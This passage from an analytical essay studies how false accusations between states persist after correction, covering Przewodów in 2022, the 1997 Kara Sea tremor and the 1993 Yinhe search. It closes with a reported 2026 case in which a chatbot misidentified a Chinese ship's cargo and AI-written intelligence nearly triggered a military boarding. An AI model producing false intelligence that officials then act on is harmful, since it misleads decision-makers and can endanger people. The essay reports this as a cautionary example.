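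Within a few hours, US and European officials were playing down the idea of a deliberate attack. Shortly after midnight, AP warned newsrooms that three US officials had contradicted its story. On Wednesday, President Biden said a Russian attack was unlikely, and NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said the missile had most likely come from Ukraine's air defenses. That afternoon, AP replaced its story with a correction.

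The Associated Press's *Correction* (2022) is only two sentences long, but it follows most of the recommendations drawn from experiments on corrections. AP repeated the false claim, called it an error, said where it had come from, and gave another explanation. AP's explanation was that the missiles were Russian-made, but Ukraine had most likely fired them at incoming Russian missiles. This accounts for the crater and the wreckage as well as the false report did, and it also shows how an honest observer could have made the mistake.

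### Who disputed the correction

AP's explanation cleared Russia of firing the missile but blamed Ukraine. According to Babel's *In Poland it was confirmed that a Ukrainian missile fell*, Zelenskyy denied that the missile was Ukrainian, and his government asked for access to the site. An alternative explanation helps readers stop believing a false claim, but if it names a new culprit, that culprit has a reason to dispute it. An explanation that blamed a faulty software update would meet less resistance, unless the company that wrote the update objected.

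Poland could show the public only some of its evidence. In The Kyiv Independent's *Polish official*, an aide to the Polish president said that Polish and American investigators had examined the fragments and the depth of the crater, and calculated the missile's direction and how much fuel it had burned. He also mentioned video recordings, which were classified.

Polish prosecutors opened an investigation on November 21, 2022. They collected the remains of the missile, questioned dozens of witnesses, and asked a military research institute to identify the missile's type, path and launch site, according to a deputy justice minister's reply to a question from a member of parliament (Myrcha, 2024).

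The findings became public ten months later, on September 26, 2023, when the newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that the missile was an S-300, a Soviet-designed air defense missile. According to the summary of that report in European Pravda's *Polish Investigators Say Ukrainian Air Defence Missile Fell in Przewodów* (2023), Ukraine had fired two missiles at one target. One hit it, and the other flew on and failed to self-destruct. This kind of S-300 can fly no more than 90 kilometers, which rules out a launch from Russia or from Belarus, which is 150 kilometers away. On September 28, Justice Minister Zbigniew Ziobro announced that the prosecutors had an "unequivocal" opinion that the missile was Ukrainian, according to The Moscow Times' *Poland Says Missile That Killed 2 in 2022 Was Ukrainian* (2023).

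AP's correction was therefore right, but the dispute continued. Ziobro complained that Ukraine had not cooperated for months. Amru's *The investigation into the fall of the rocket in Pshevodovo was suspended* reports that the prosecutors later halted their work for this reason, and that in October 2024 they were still waiting for legal assistance from both Ukraine and the United States. A year later, Poland's former president, Andrzej Duda, said in an interview that Zelenskyy had pressed Poland to blame Russia in order to draw Poland into the war (Hungarian Conservative, *Poland's Ex-President Duda Exposes How Ukraine Tries to Pull Allies into War*). The lasting resentment in this case was between two allies, one of which had backed the false charge after the other had dropped it.

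The incident also left Russia with a grievance, or at least something it could use as one. Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, tweeted that it proved the West was waging a hybrid war and moving closer to a world war, Semafor reported. Russian officials could now cite a real case in which Western media had blamed Russia too quickly, even when a later accusation was true.

Polish public opinion hardly changed. The polling institute CBOS surveyed 1,038 Poles that month, some of them just after the explosion. In its report, *Opinions on the development of nuclear energy*, 75 percent thought the war in Ukraine threatened Poland's security, compared with 76 percent in October. Support for accepting Ukrainian refugees rose from 76 to 83 percent. In another poll, described in The Kyiv Independent's *Survey*, about 70 percent expected no change in relations with Ukraine and 20.6 percent expected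 them to get worse.

These figures suggest that the blast and the dispute did little immediate harm, but they don't show how many people went on believing AP's first report, because none of the questions asked who had fired the missile. It would be hard to find out now, because a Russian missile did fall in the same part of Poland on July 30, 2026. European Pravda's *38% of Poles dissatisfied with government response to Russian missile incident* (2026) reports a survey about the government's response to that missile. If a pollster now asked whether a Russian missile had hit eastern Poland, "yes" would be the correct answer, even from people who were thinking of 2022.

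Stoltenberg cleared Russia of firing the missile but still blamed its war for the incident. This is a reasonable view, since Ukraine would not have been firing air defense missiles if Russia had not been attacking it. It also let people accept the correction without thinking any better of Russia.

### A tremor near a nuclear test site

The 1997 accusation began with activity that looked suspicious. Russia had tested no nuclear weapons since 1990, and in 1996 it had signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions of any size. But in August 1997, satellite photographs showed technicians lowering equipment into the ground at its test site on Novaya Zemlya, a group of Arctic islands, and running cables from the holes to nearby buildings. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997), a front-page Washington Post article, quotes an analyst who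 called the activity "a dead ringer" for past tests. On August 14, the US Air Force sent a plane with radiation detectors downwind of the site, but it found nothing.

Early on Saturday, August 16, seismic stations in northern Europe and Russia recorded a small tremor. About an hour later, computers at an international monitoring center in Arlington, Virginia, located it under the Kara Sea, more than 60 miles from Novaya Zemlya. Two days later, the center's experts confirmed the location.

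Accounts of the first analysis differ. Ringdal (1997), in *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997*, wrote that the analysis had not ruled out a location on land and that the signals had resembled those of an explosion. Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, wrote that the automatic location was close to the experts' later estimate and that the margins of error lay entirely at sea, whichever model of the Earth's structure one used. Either way, the doubt about the location should have lasted only a few days.

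The CIA heard about the tremor from the Air Force on August 18 and called an emergency meeting of about ten specialists from several agencies. The specialists set aside the readings from Russia and Sweden because they thought the sensors there were not properly calibrated. They concluded that the tremor had probably occurred at sea but could have been at the test site.

Policymakers, however, received a CIA alert that placed the tremor at the test site without qualification and gave the coordinates of an earlier Russian nuclear test instead of the likely location at sea. Intelligence officials later told Smith that this was an error they could not explain.

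On August 20, the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy at the White House, called a meeting and ordered diplomats to get an explanation from Moscow. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador and complained strongly, and the senior US diplomat in Moscow made a similar complaint. The council also prepared a statement in case the story leaked. It described a seismic event "with explosive characteristics" near the Russian test range, without specifying what kind of explosion it might have been.

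The next day, Frode Ringdal, who directed Norway's seismological center, sent the Pentagon a long fax. He wrote that he was quite confident the tremor had occurred offshore, at least 100 kilometers from the test site. Sykes (1997), in *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating*, reports that the fax went to Ralph Alewine, who ran the Pentagon's nuclear treaty programs. The U.S. government released its statement on August 27 anyway. The Washington Times broke the story the next day and quoted Alewine on the tremor's explosive characteristics. Russia's atomic energy ministry told Kudrik (1997), a writer for the environmental group Bellona, that Russia was complying with its moratorium on nuclear explosions.

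On August 29, the New York Times used the headline "U.S. Suspects Russia set off Nuclear Test." Sykes notes that the articles treated the question as open, but the officials they quoted leaned toward an explosion. The Washington Times reported that the depth of the suspected test was zero, which did not fit an earthquake under the sea. But nobody had measured the depth. Analysts had no data from a nearby station, so they had set it to zero, which is common practice for small, shallow earthquakes.

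### How seismologists recognized an earthquake

The location was the strongest evidence against a secret test. The sea there is about 400 meters deep, so a test under it would have required a huge drilling operation that somebody would have noticed.

The shape of the signals also suggested an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions and mainly produces compression waves. In an earthquake, rock slides along a fault, which produces stronger shear waves. Richards and Kim compared the tremor with Soviet nuclear tests recorded at the same station in Finland and found that its compression waves were weak relative to its shear waves, as in an earthquake.

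Compression waves also travel faster than shear waves, so the delay between their arrivals grows with distance, like the delay between lightning and thunder. At the Finnish station, the delay was about eight seconds longer than for a Soviet test in 1990. Richards and Kim considered this alone clear evidence that the tremor had not occurred at the test site. A smaller tremor followed about four hours later, as often happens after earthquakes.

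By mid-September, the US government had most of this information. The table compares what the evidence had shown with what officials were saying in public.

| 1997 | What the evidence had shown | What US officials said in public |
|---|---|---|
| Late August | Norwegian seismologists had placed the tremor at sea | It had "explosive characteristics" |
| September | The CIA's committee had found no link to the test site, and British scientists had matched the tremor to an earthquake in 1986 | It happened 130 km from the test site, but was "unresolved" |
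| Mid-October | Two months of searching had found no radioactivity, blast sounds or drilling | It was "more likely than not explosive" |
| November 4 | An outside panel had reviewed all the evidence | It was not nuclear, but may have been an explosion |

The quotation in the October row comes from Robert Bell, who directed defense programs at the National Security Council. He told Smith this about six weeks after the CIA's committee concluded in a classified report that the tremor had nothing to do with the test site. Smith suggests that the finding had not reached the council. The original alert, marked high priority, had led to a White House meeting within two days.

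### Why the CIA held on

The activity at the test site remained suspicious after seismologists explained the tremor. Russia said it was carrying out experiments related to nuclear weapons that involved no nuclear fission, and the United States had run similar ones in Nevada that summer. Harold P. Smith, a senior Pentagon official, thought the activity had left analysts "spring-loaded" to see a test. In the odds calculation, they could reasonably start with high odds of a test, but the tremor's location far out at sea should have lowered those odds.

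Embarrassment probably also played a part. Some US officials and independent scientists told the Washington Post that the CIA and senior policymakers were reluctant to admit a diplomatic and scientific blunder. According to Richards and Kim, if officials accepted that the tremor was an earthquake, critics would ask why it had taken them so long, and if they did not, critics would ask for their evidence. The first question got harder to answer every week, which gave officials a reason to delay further. Sykes adds that once an allegation has gone up the chain of command, it is hard for high officials to say that it was false.

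The Defense Department also stopped the monitoring center's director from telling a scientific meeting on September 25 that the tremor was most likely an earthquake. It withdrew its permission for the talk at the last minute. The official who canceled the talk said nobody had properly reviewed the paper yet, but others privately called the cancellation censorship. About 200 specialists therefore did not hear the explanation from the people who had located the tremor.

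The CIA gave a more respectable reason for not dropping its suspicion. It had no evidence of an explosion, but it hesitated to call the tremor an earthquake because it had little data on earlier earthquakes in the area. "We like our judgment to be based on positive evidence," one official told Smith. Some officials also wanted to find out whether the hull of an old nuclear submarine dumped in the Kara Sea had collapsed.

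This caution would have been reasonable if the CIA had been equally cautious about raising the suspicion. In August, it had sent out an alert about a probable nuclear test after two days, on partial data. But it wanted proof of an earthquake before clearing Russia, even though British scientists had already found a close match. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* (1997), a study from Los Alamos, one of the US government's nuclear weapons laboratories, concluded that same November that the event was an earthquake.

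Inspectors could not settle the question on the spot either, because the treaty allows inspections of suspicious events only once it has entered into force. In 1993, by contrast, a search of the Chinese cargo ship Yinhe disproved the United States' allegation that it was carrying chemical weapons ingredients.

### A retraction that kept part of the charge

On November 4, 80 days after the tremor, the CIA released the findings of an outside panel in a statement that its press officers were to give out only "in response to query." The CIA withdrew the main charge, stating that the tremor was almost certainly unrelated to the test site and "was not nuclear."

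The rest of the statement weakened this. The CIA said experts could not be certain whether the tremor was an explosion or an earthquake. Yet one of the panel's four members, the seismologist Eugene Herrin, had told the Washington Post in October that it was an earthquake and "not an ambiguous event." The CIA also repeated that Russia had carried out experiments related to nuclear weapons at the site in mid-August. It did not mention that the treaty permits such experiments if they produce no nuclear explosion, which many readers would not have known.

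It also left out the wrong coordinates and the protests to Moscow. It said that intelligence agencies had met the deadlines policymakers expected, and that the episode showed how hard it is to identify very small tests. It withdrew the accusation without refuting it, since it did not explain how the mistake had happened or what had caused the tremor. In the Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime*, a commentator complained that the CIA had been more concerned with justifying its slowness than with clarifying what had happened.

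Some news reports weakened the retraction further. RFE/RL began its story by saying the tremor was "probably not" caused by a Russian nuclear weapons test, although it quoted the retraction's firmer wording later.

The newsletter that published Sykes's article complained in its introduction that reports of false alarms never get as much press attention as the alarms themselves. Neither the newsletter nor Sykes counted stories or readers, and Smith's article did put the mistake on a front page. But Sykes gave the example of five small earthquakes near Novaya Zemlya since 1986, including the 1997 tremor, that the Defense Department had found suspicious or hard to explain. Closer study resolved all five. According to Sykes, the press did not report the earlier findings at the time, and did not mention them when it covered the accusation in August 1997.

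### The tremor in later debates

Both opponents and supporters of the test ban treaty went on using the tremor in their arguments. *Nuclear Weapons* (Medalia, 2001), a briefing from the research service of the US Congress, describes what each side said. The Center for Security Policy, an advocacy group that opposed the treaty, argued that Russia and others could hide small tests by exploiting uncertainty about their signals. Senator Jon Kyl, another opponent, said that governments with a treaty to protect seldom want to accuse their partners of breaking it. The tremor was an odd example to use for this, because the government had accused its partner within days and been wrong. Supporters replied that the sensors had detected a very small event, and that the treaty would allow inspections.

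The Senate rejected the treaty on October 13, 1999, by 51 votes to 48. Sykes had predicted that the tremor would play a key role in the debate over verifying the treaty, but little evidence connects the accusation to the vote. The Congressional Record (1999) shows that Kyl opened the case against the treaty on October 8 with the reliability of America's own warheads, which he believed would suffer without testing. Opponents also argued that nobody could verify the treaty, but Bellona linked this argument to newer Russian experiments in 1998 and 1999. The Washington Post had also just reported that the CIA did not think it could monitor very small tests well enough. The treaty fell 19 votes short of the required two-thirds majority and would almost certainly have failed even without the tremor.

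It is easier to show that the charge survived inside government. The main text of Medalia's March 2001 briefing correctly reports that the CIA and the White House had formally dropped the claim. But its first-page summary says that "some suspect" Russia of a small nuclear test in August 1997 and doesn't mention the retraction. Some people may still have suspected a test because of the activity at the site. But a member of Congress who read only the summary would have learned about the suspicion and not about the correction, which the CIA had issued more than three years earlier.

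The same thing happened at other points in these two cases. The CIA's specialists thought the tremor had probably occurred at sea, but the alert did not mention their doubts. The CBS reporter said the missiles could have been Ukrainian, but the network's post left this out. When people shorten a report, they tend to keep the accusation and cut the qualification. Officials and legislators with little time rely on the short version, so they are especially likely to miss a correction.

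A later chronology by the Congressional Research Service (2005) shows that this is avoidable. It lists the accusation under August 28, 1997, and the withdrawal two entries later, under November 4, so anyone who looks up the accusation is likely to see the withdrawal too.

Meanwhile, within weeks of the tremor, the suspicion had begun to rest on other evidence. Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Test on Novaya Zemlya* acknowledged that the tremor might well prove to be an earthquake, but pointed to hints that Russia was carrying out small experiments at the site. By March 2001, US intelligence experts were bitterly divided over whether Russia was conducting nuclear tests with a force as low as a few grams of TNT, according to a New York Times report that Medalia cites. Seismologists had been able to check the 1997 accusation and show that it was false, but the newer one was much harder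 to disprove because no seismic station could detect such a small test.

The later suspicions may be true. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* notes that US arms control reports since 2019 have suggested that Russia and China are probably testing in secret. Those charges are unresolved and rest partly on other evidence, so they do not count as damage from the 1997 mistake.

The mistake did some damage to the accuser. In February 2026, a US official told a United Nations conference that China had carried out a hidden nuclear explosion in June 2020. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) reports that independent experts who doubted the claim recalled how the CIA had mistaken an earthquake for a Russian test. More than 28 years later, that error was still a reason to distrust American accusations, even though the one about China may be true.

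### Why one correction took a day and the other ten weeks

| | Poland, 2022 | Kara Sea, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the false charge | AP, citing one unnamed official, and then Ukraine's president | US officials |
| Time from the public charge to its withdrawal | 1 day | 69 days |
| Who withdrew it | AP, but not Ukraine's president | The CIA, after an outside review |
| Explanation offered instead | A stray Ukrainian missile | None |
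| What survived | A dispute between Poland and Ukraine, and blame on Russia for the war | The charge of weapons experiments, and a line in a briefing for Congress |

Less of the original charge appears to have survived in the Polish case, probably partly because it was withdrawn quickly. AP's report was public for a day, which was long enough for headlines and speeches but too short for many people to use it in reports and policy arguments. The 1997 charge stood for ten weeks, during which President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate and both sides started using the tremor in their arguments.

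But the cases differ in too many other ways for speed alone to explain the outcomes. In Poland, investigators could collect pieces of the missile on friendly territory. The only evidence from the Kara Sea was seismic records, which most people cannot read. AP also gave a clear alternative explanation, while the CIA gave none. The 1997 accusation against Russia was partly a claim of concealment, because it alleged a secret test, and such claims are harder to dispel.

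The accusers also had different reasons to correct the record quickly. AP needs the outlets that buy its reports to trust their accuracy. NATO's leaders wanted a quick correction because the false claim could have drawn them into a war with Russia, and clearing Russia was a side effect. In 1997, the mistake mainly hurt Russia and the supporters of a treaty, and admitting it would have embarrassed the officials who had to make the correction.

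A's accusation against B would begin like the one in 1997, as a government's public charge based on secret evidence. A took three weeks to withdraw it, which is quick for a government but long enough for the charge to enter allied intelligence reports and parliamentary briefings. If the accusation had brought the two countries close to war, A's allies would probably have pushed for a faster and clearer correction. Few officials in A would have much reason to track down the copies in those reports and briefings if the charge only embarrassed B.

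## How the accused state remembers

B's government would keep its own record of A's accusation and have more reason than A to go on citing it. China has had a grievance of this kind since 1993, when the United States wrongly said that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Six weeks after the first American complaint, a US representative signed a certificate confirming that the chemicals were not on board, which was clearer than anything Russia got over the Kara Sea tremor. But the United States refused to apologize, and some of its officials kept looking for a version of the charge that could still be true. A Chinese diplomat was still retelling the story nearly two decades later.

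### The intelligence and the voyage

The Yinhe left the Chinese port of Dalian on July 15, 1993. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemicals on Chinese Ship Usable for Arms, U.S. Says* (1993), US intelligence had learned earlier that summer that Iran had ordered large amounts of chemical weapons ingredients from China, and it tracked and photographed the ship from the day it sailed. Officials expressed no doubt to the newspaper that the ship was carrying "tens of tons" of thiodiglycol, which is used in mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, which is used in nerve gas.

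John Tkacik, then the State Department's chief China analyst, described the discussions in a 2001 interview excerpted by van Heijst. Officials thought they had "solid gold" intelligence, and it went into the president's daily brief. Someone asked whether China was setting them up, but the CIA worried that China would get rid of the evidence if it heard about the suspicion. So American diplomats first asked only whether Chinese law allowed such sales (it did not), and waited to name the ship until it had left Chinese ports. Waiting protected the evidence, but it meant the cargo could no longer be checked in those ports, where checking would have been easiest.

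At Singapore, Tkacik recalled, customs officers found the suspect container on the ship's manifest. They could not open it because the containers were too tightly packed. They had confirmed that the container was there, which said nothing about its contents. (Tkacik was speaking from memory, and put the next stop, Jakarta, in late August, when the ship was already near the Persian Gulf. His details are less reliable than his outline.)

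The United States began raising the matter privately on July 23. China made it public on the weekend of August 7, denying the charge and protesting that the Americans were blocking the ship. It also suggested that the two countries inspect the cargo together at the first port where the ship unloaded, according to *Chinese Ship Stopped by U.S* (1993), an Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times.

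By then the Yinhe had nowhere to unload. Several Gulf states had refused to let it dock, apparently to stay out of the dispute, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993). American warships and planes followed the ship, but the United States had no legal right to board it on the high seas. The United States and China negotiated for weeks, mostly in Beijing, while a supply vessel brought the crew food and water.

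Both governments were willing to have the ship searched, but on different terms. Washington at first wanted its own warships to do it, and Beijing refused, according to another AP story, the Roanoke Times' *China Rebukes U.S. Error* (1993). Sha Zukang, who led the Chinese inspection team, later said in the Shanghai Daily's *Renowned diplomat Sha Zukang puts bluntness and charisma to advantage* that refusing a search would make the American claims more believable, while agreeing to one would insult the nation's honor. His superiors agreed because they considered the insult the lesser evil.

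### What the inspection settled

The Yinhe docked at Dammam in Saudi Arabia, which was friendly with both China and the United States. Saudi and Chinese officials directed the search together, and American experts advised the Saudis. Before the search started, the United States told China that it would not accept financial liability, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Chemical Chronology* (2012).

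The search began on August 28. Tkacik said the Americans went straight to the container they suspected and found toys and ballpoint pens. The inspectors then searched the rest of the cargo, which news reports put at between 600 and 782 containers. They found some chemicals, according to AP's sources, but apparently not the suspect shipment.

On September 4, representatives of all three governments signed a certificate that the ship was not carrying the chemicals. The signers included an unnamed American technical adviser to the Saudis, according to a New York Times report by Patrick Tyler, reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Yinhe Incident* (2008). The United States also promised to tell the governments of the ship's remaining ports about the result so that it could unload. Unlike an ordinary retraction, this would send the correction to governments that might otherwise have acted on the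 charge.

Outsiders did not have to take China's word for the result, because American experts had helped search the ship and an American had signed the finding. But the inspectors could establish only what was on the ship when it reached Dammam, not what it had carried six weeks earlier or what somebody in China had planned to load.

A clean search can even make these other possibilities look more likely. Suppose that in late August an observer saw a 60 percent chance that the chemicals were still on board, a 10 percent chance that the crew had already got rid of them, and a 30 percent chance that they had never been there (all invented figures). If a full search would miss the chemicals one time in a hundred, the chance of dumping after a clean search is:

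0.10 / (0.60 × 0.01 + 0.10 + 0.30) ≈ 0.25

The search helped China a lot, because the chance that the ship never carried the chemicals rose from 30 to 74 percent. But the chance of dumping also rose, from 10 to 25 percent, although nobody has found any sign of it. Both rose because the search ruled out the main version of the charge, and its probability shifted to the remaining explanations.

Evidence about the voyage can bring the figure down again. If the observer thinks the Americans had an 80 percent chance of noticing any dumping, and they reported none, the chance falls to 6 percent. There were good reasons to think they would have noticed. *Yinhe incident shows US in a bad light*, in the South China Morning Post, points out that the US Navy watched the ship all the way. The crew would also have had to remove tens of tons of chemicals from a tightly packed hold.

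### How the charge changed

Some American officials nevertheless told reporters that the chemicals had been on the ship when it left China. "You can't track a ship minute by minute," one said in the Los Angeles Times article *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. Others suspected a Chinese "sting" to embarrass Washington. The table traces the charge from the first public accusation to Tkacik's interview.

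| Date | Who was speaking | Their version |
|---|---|---|
| August 1993 | Intelligence officials | The ship is carrying the chemicals |
| September 1993 | Anonymous officials | It left China with them, and somebody unloaded or dumped them on the way |
| September 1993 | Other anonymous officials | China may have planted the intelligence |
| April 1997 | Robert Einhorn, State Department | Somebody meant to load the chemicals, but they were not on the ship |
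| March 2001 | John Tkacik | It was a setup or bad luck, and analysts never found out which |

Inspectors could test the first version by opening containers. The later versions concern the ship's earlier movements or people's intentions, which are much harder to check. They also contradict one another, since the crew could not have dumped chemicals that were never loaded.

Supporters of the sting theory accused China of hiding a trick instead of chemicals. They pointed out that China had publicized the dispute itself and, by its own account, had proposed a third-party inspection as early as August 4. An innocent government might well have done the same. These actions were strong evidence that the ship was clean, but they could not show whether China had planned the incident. As with Iraq's aluminum tubes, people who already suspected deception could fit innocent behavior into their theory.

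The 1997 version is more plausible. Einhorn gave it at a U.S. Senate hearing, where he said that American intelligence had done a good job and that China had "lucked out." He offered to explain why the goods were missing, but only in a closed session. Di Hua, a research associate at Stanford University, had given a compatible account in 1994, arguing that the chemicals were on the ship's original manifest, that Chinese customs had restricted them, and that the government had not known about the shipment beforehand.

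If Einhorn's version is right, the Americans had discovered a real order and wrongly assumed it had shipped. Their public accusation was still false. His version may be a reasonable defense of the analysts, but it also let officials admit the cargo was innocent while still suspecting China.

### Good faith without an apology

China demanded a public apology and compensation. The ship's owner, the China Ocean Shipping Company, claimed $12.93 million for lost revenue and damage to its reputation, and threatened legal action. The State Department rejected the claim, noting that China had consented to the search.

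Its spokesman, Mike McCurry, called the inconvenience to the ship and to the Saudi and Chinese governments "unfortunate" and thanked China for its "cooperative and forthright assistance." He said the information had come from several credible sources. Other officials told Tyler that the United States would not apologize. They said it had acted in good faith, even though all its sources had been mistaken.

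This defense has some merit. A government that waited for certainty before acting on reports of chemical weapons would let many real shipments through. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, worried that the mistake would make everyone "super-cautious." Good faith rebuts the charge of malice, but China was also asking who should pay for the delay. A driver who skids on ice into a parked car may have done nothing wrong, yet few people would expect its owner to pay for the repair.

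A senior official made the defense harder to believe by telling the Los Angeles Times that he didn't care whether the chemicals had been on the ship, because the point was to show that the United States would act. A Chinese reader could fairly conclude that he cared more about sending that message than about whether the charge was true.

### One false charge as an answer to others

China almost immediately used the case against other accusations. In late August, the United States had imposed sanctions on China for allegedly selling parts of M-11 missiles to Pakistan. The day after the certificate, Chinese officials and journalists carefully described the Yinhe allegations in the same language they used for the missile charge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. They implied that if American intelligence had been wrong about the ship,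 it could be wrong about the missiles.

The official magazine Outlook called the Yinhe accusation part of a pattern and blamed Americans who were "obsessed with the Cold War mentality," according to the South China Morning Post's *Washington told to learn from Yinhe*.

The mistake justified trusting American intelligence somewhat less, especially for people who could not see the evidence, but it was not a good reason to dismiss the missile charge, which concerned a different shipment in a different year. Einhorn testified in 1997 that the United States was confident China had transferred M-11-related equipment and technology to Pakistan in November 1992, though it had not concluded that complete missiles were involved.

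The same applies to later accusations about Iran. In November 1995, a US defense official told Congress that Chinese firms had given Iran some of the ingredients for chemical weapons and helped it build chemical plants. Einhorn said in 1997 that Chinese companies were still selling Iran chemicals and equipment with both civilian and military uses, although he denied that they were shipping finished poison gas. If the American account is right, anyone who dismissed these charges because of the Yinhe was mistaken.

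Some people who remembered the Yinhe case still took new charges against China seriously. After a 1995 report that China might be helping Iran build ballistic missiles, the South China Morning Post's *Time to bury the hatchets* cited the Yinhe as an example of Washington accusing too quickly. But the newspaper, published in what was then British Hong Kong, added that few people would be surprised if the report were true, given China's record of missile sales.

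Tkacik remembered a stronger reaction. From then on, he said, Chinese officials answered American claims about intelligence by pointing to the Yinhe and saying, in effect, "We're not listening to you anymore." They still listened to some extent. After a later dispute over ring magnets sold to Pakistan's nuclear program, China promised not to assist nuclear facilities outside international safeguards. Einhorn thought the threat of American sanctions had contributed to that promise.

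The ring magnet case also shows how a false charge could do harm beyond propaganda. If a government knows that an accusation is true, an earlier false one only helps it deny the charge in public. But Einhorn found it credible that China's senior leaders had not known about the magnet sale, which was probably worth less than $70,000. Leaders who don't know what happened can learn of it from a foreign accusation, but a previous false alarm gives them a sincere reason to ignore it. B's leaders could likewise dismiss a true accusation if one of their own laboratories hid an accident from them.

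### The story about GPS

In many later versions of the story, the United States also cut off the Yinhe's access to the Global Positioning System (GPS), leaving the crew lost at sea, and China built its own satellite navigation system, Beidou, to prevent a repeat. The EurAsian Times' *“Breathing Fire” After Yinhe Embarrassment* repeated the story about 31 years after the incident. It reported that Chinese state media had regularly cited the Yinhe to justify Beidou, but that many Western scholars think China's interest in such a system predates the incident.

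The evidence for the GPS claim is weak. The Los Angeles Times reported on August 24, 1993, that warships were shadowing the ship, as did AP and the New York Times on September 6. Between them, the reports also covered the closed ports and the crew's shortage of water, but none mentions GPS. This doesn't rule out interference, because AP and the New York Times printed only extracts from China's long official protest. But a deliberate attack on a civilian ship's navigation would have been one of China's best complaints, and it would be odd for all three reports to omit it. The closed ports are enough to explain why the ship stopped. GPS satellites also broadcast to every receiver in view, so the Americans could not have switched off the signal for just one ship. They would have had to jam or degrade it over an area, which could have affected other vessels, including their own.

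The claim about Beidou is partly plausible. Chinese engineers drew up a plan for satellite navigation in 1983, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *To Be More Precise*, so the idea predates the Yinhe incident. The government approved the program in 1994, the year after the incident, and launched the first satellite in October 2000 (Beijing Review, 2009). *The Research, Development, and Acquisition Process for the Beidou Navigation Satellite Programs* (Pollpeter, Besha and Krolikowski, 2014) reports that Beidou had met early resistance inside China. The incident might have helped Beidou's supporters win the argument, but the dates alone cannot show that it did.

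A retired senior Chinese military official said that an "unforgettable humiliation" during the 1996 Taiwan Strait missile crisis had prompted China to build its own global navigation system, Chan reported in *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*. Some later accounts apply his phrase to the Yinhe incident instead.

A grievance can grow even after the accuser has conceded the facts. The United States falsely accused China in 1993, and people who retell the story now add a doubtful claim about American wrongdoing.

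### An apology that did not persuade

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States apologized this time, so the case helps show what an apology might have changed in 1993, although the bombing did far more harm than the delay of a ship and did not begin with a false accusation.

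The United States said the CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav military supply office, had used a badly flawed method to locate it, and had then checked the target against databases that did not contain the Chinese embassy's correct address. War on the Rocks' *Bombs over Belgrade* quotes the Chinese government's reply that it had "taken note of the apology" but found the explanations "anything but convincing."

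China had some grounds for doubting that the bombing was a mistake. This was the only target in the campaign that the CIA had selected, and Amnesty International found that the information needed to avoid the mistake was publicly available. That November, the British newspaper The Observer reported that the Americans had bombed the embassy on purpose, which American and British officials denied. Twenty years later, according to War on the Rocks, most people in China still considered the attack deliberate, while Americans had largely forgotten it.

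The apology was weak evidence about motives for the same reason that B's denial is weak evidence of innocence. A government that had bombed the embassy on purpose and wanted to hide it would also have apologized. To persuade China, the United States needed evidence that Chinese investigators could check themselves, which would have meant giving them access to the CIA's work on the target.

Still, the apology and the diplomacy around it probably helped end the crisis. The violent protests in China died down within a week, and the two presidents spoke by telephone. The United States later agreed to pay for the deaths, injuries and damage in Belgrade, and China agreed to pay for the damage protesters had done to American diplomatic buildings. They could settle these claims without agreeing on what had happened.

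An apology might have achieved more in 1993, because all three governments had already agreed that the ship was not carrying the chemicals, so China did not need to trust an American explanation. It wanted the United States to admit that it had wronged China and to pay for the delay. A payment of $13 million would have been a small price for removing that complaint, though it might also have encouraged other shippers to demand money after a search. But the apology would have achieved little if anonymous officials had kept telling reporters that the crew had dumped the chemicals.

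### What the grievance changed

Nobody has measured how much the Yinhe dispute changed Chinese policy. In the short run, the government did not break with Washington. President Jiang Zemin called for more trust and cooperation with the United States and less confrontation, although hardliners thought his reaction weak. In December 1995, China adopted regulations on exports of chemicals covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and by April 1997 it was preparing to become a full party to the treaty. The dispute evidently did not turn China against all controls on chemicals. It may have made Chinese officials less cooperative in ways that left no public trace, or had no lasting effect on them.

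Frequent retelling is not a good measure of the damage either, because governments and officials can benefit from keeping a grievance alive. Joseph Fewsmith, a China specialist at Boston University, told a congressional hearing in April 2001 that people had repeatedly cited the Yinhe as a case of American bullying. But stories of national humiliation help the Communist Party stay in power, according to War on the Rocks. The Yinhe also made Sha famous and helped his career. In his interview he compared it to the Cuban missile crisis and said that the United States had "lost face."

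A state can sincerely feel a grievance and also find it useful, and its public statements rarely show which matters more. Historians would learn more from what Chinese officials wrote to one another that August, before they knew an American would sign the certificate.

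## What a false charge of a hidden AI incident would leave behind

In the spring of 2026, more than 30 years after the Yinhe dispute, American forces again prepared to search a Chinese ship because of false intelligence. This time the error came from a chatbot, and officials noticed it before anyone boarded the ship or publicly accused China.

### A chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to an intelligence report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

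An analyst asked a chatbot to assess information from Special Operations Command Pacific about the ship's manifest, according to TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*, which summarizes CNN's story. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) adds that the analyst used the chatbot to combine secret intercepts with public sources. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI to write up the result as an intelligence report.

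The military planned an interception. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the report more closely, realized that AI had produced at least part of it, and called off the operation. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, and it remains unclear what the ship was really carrying.

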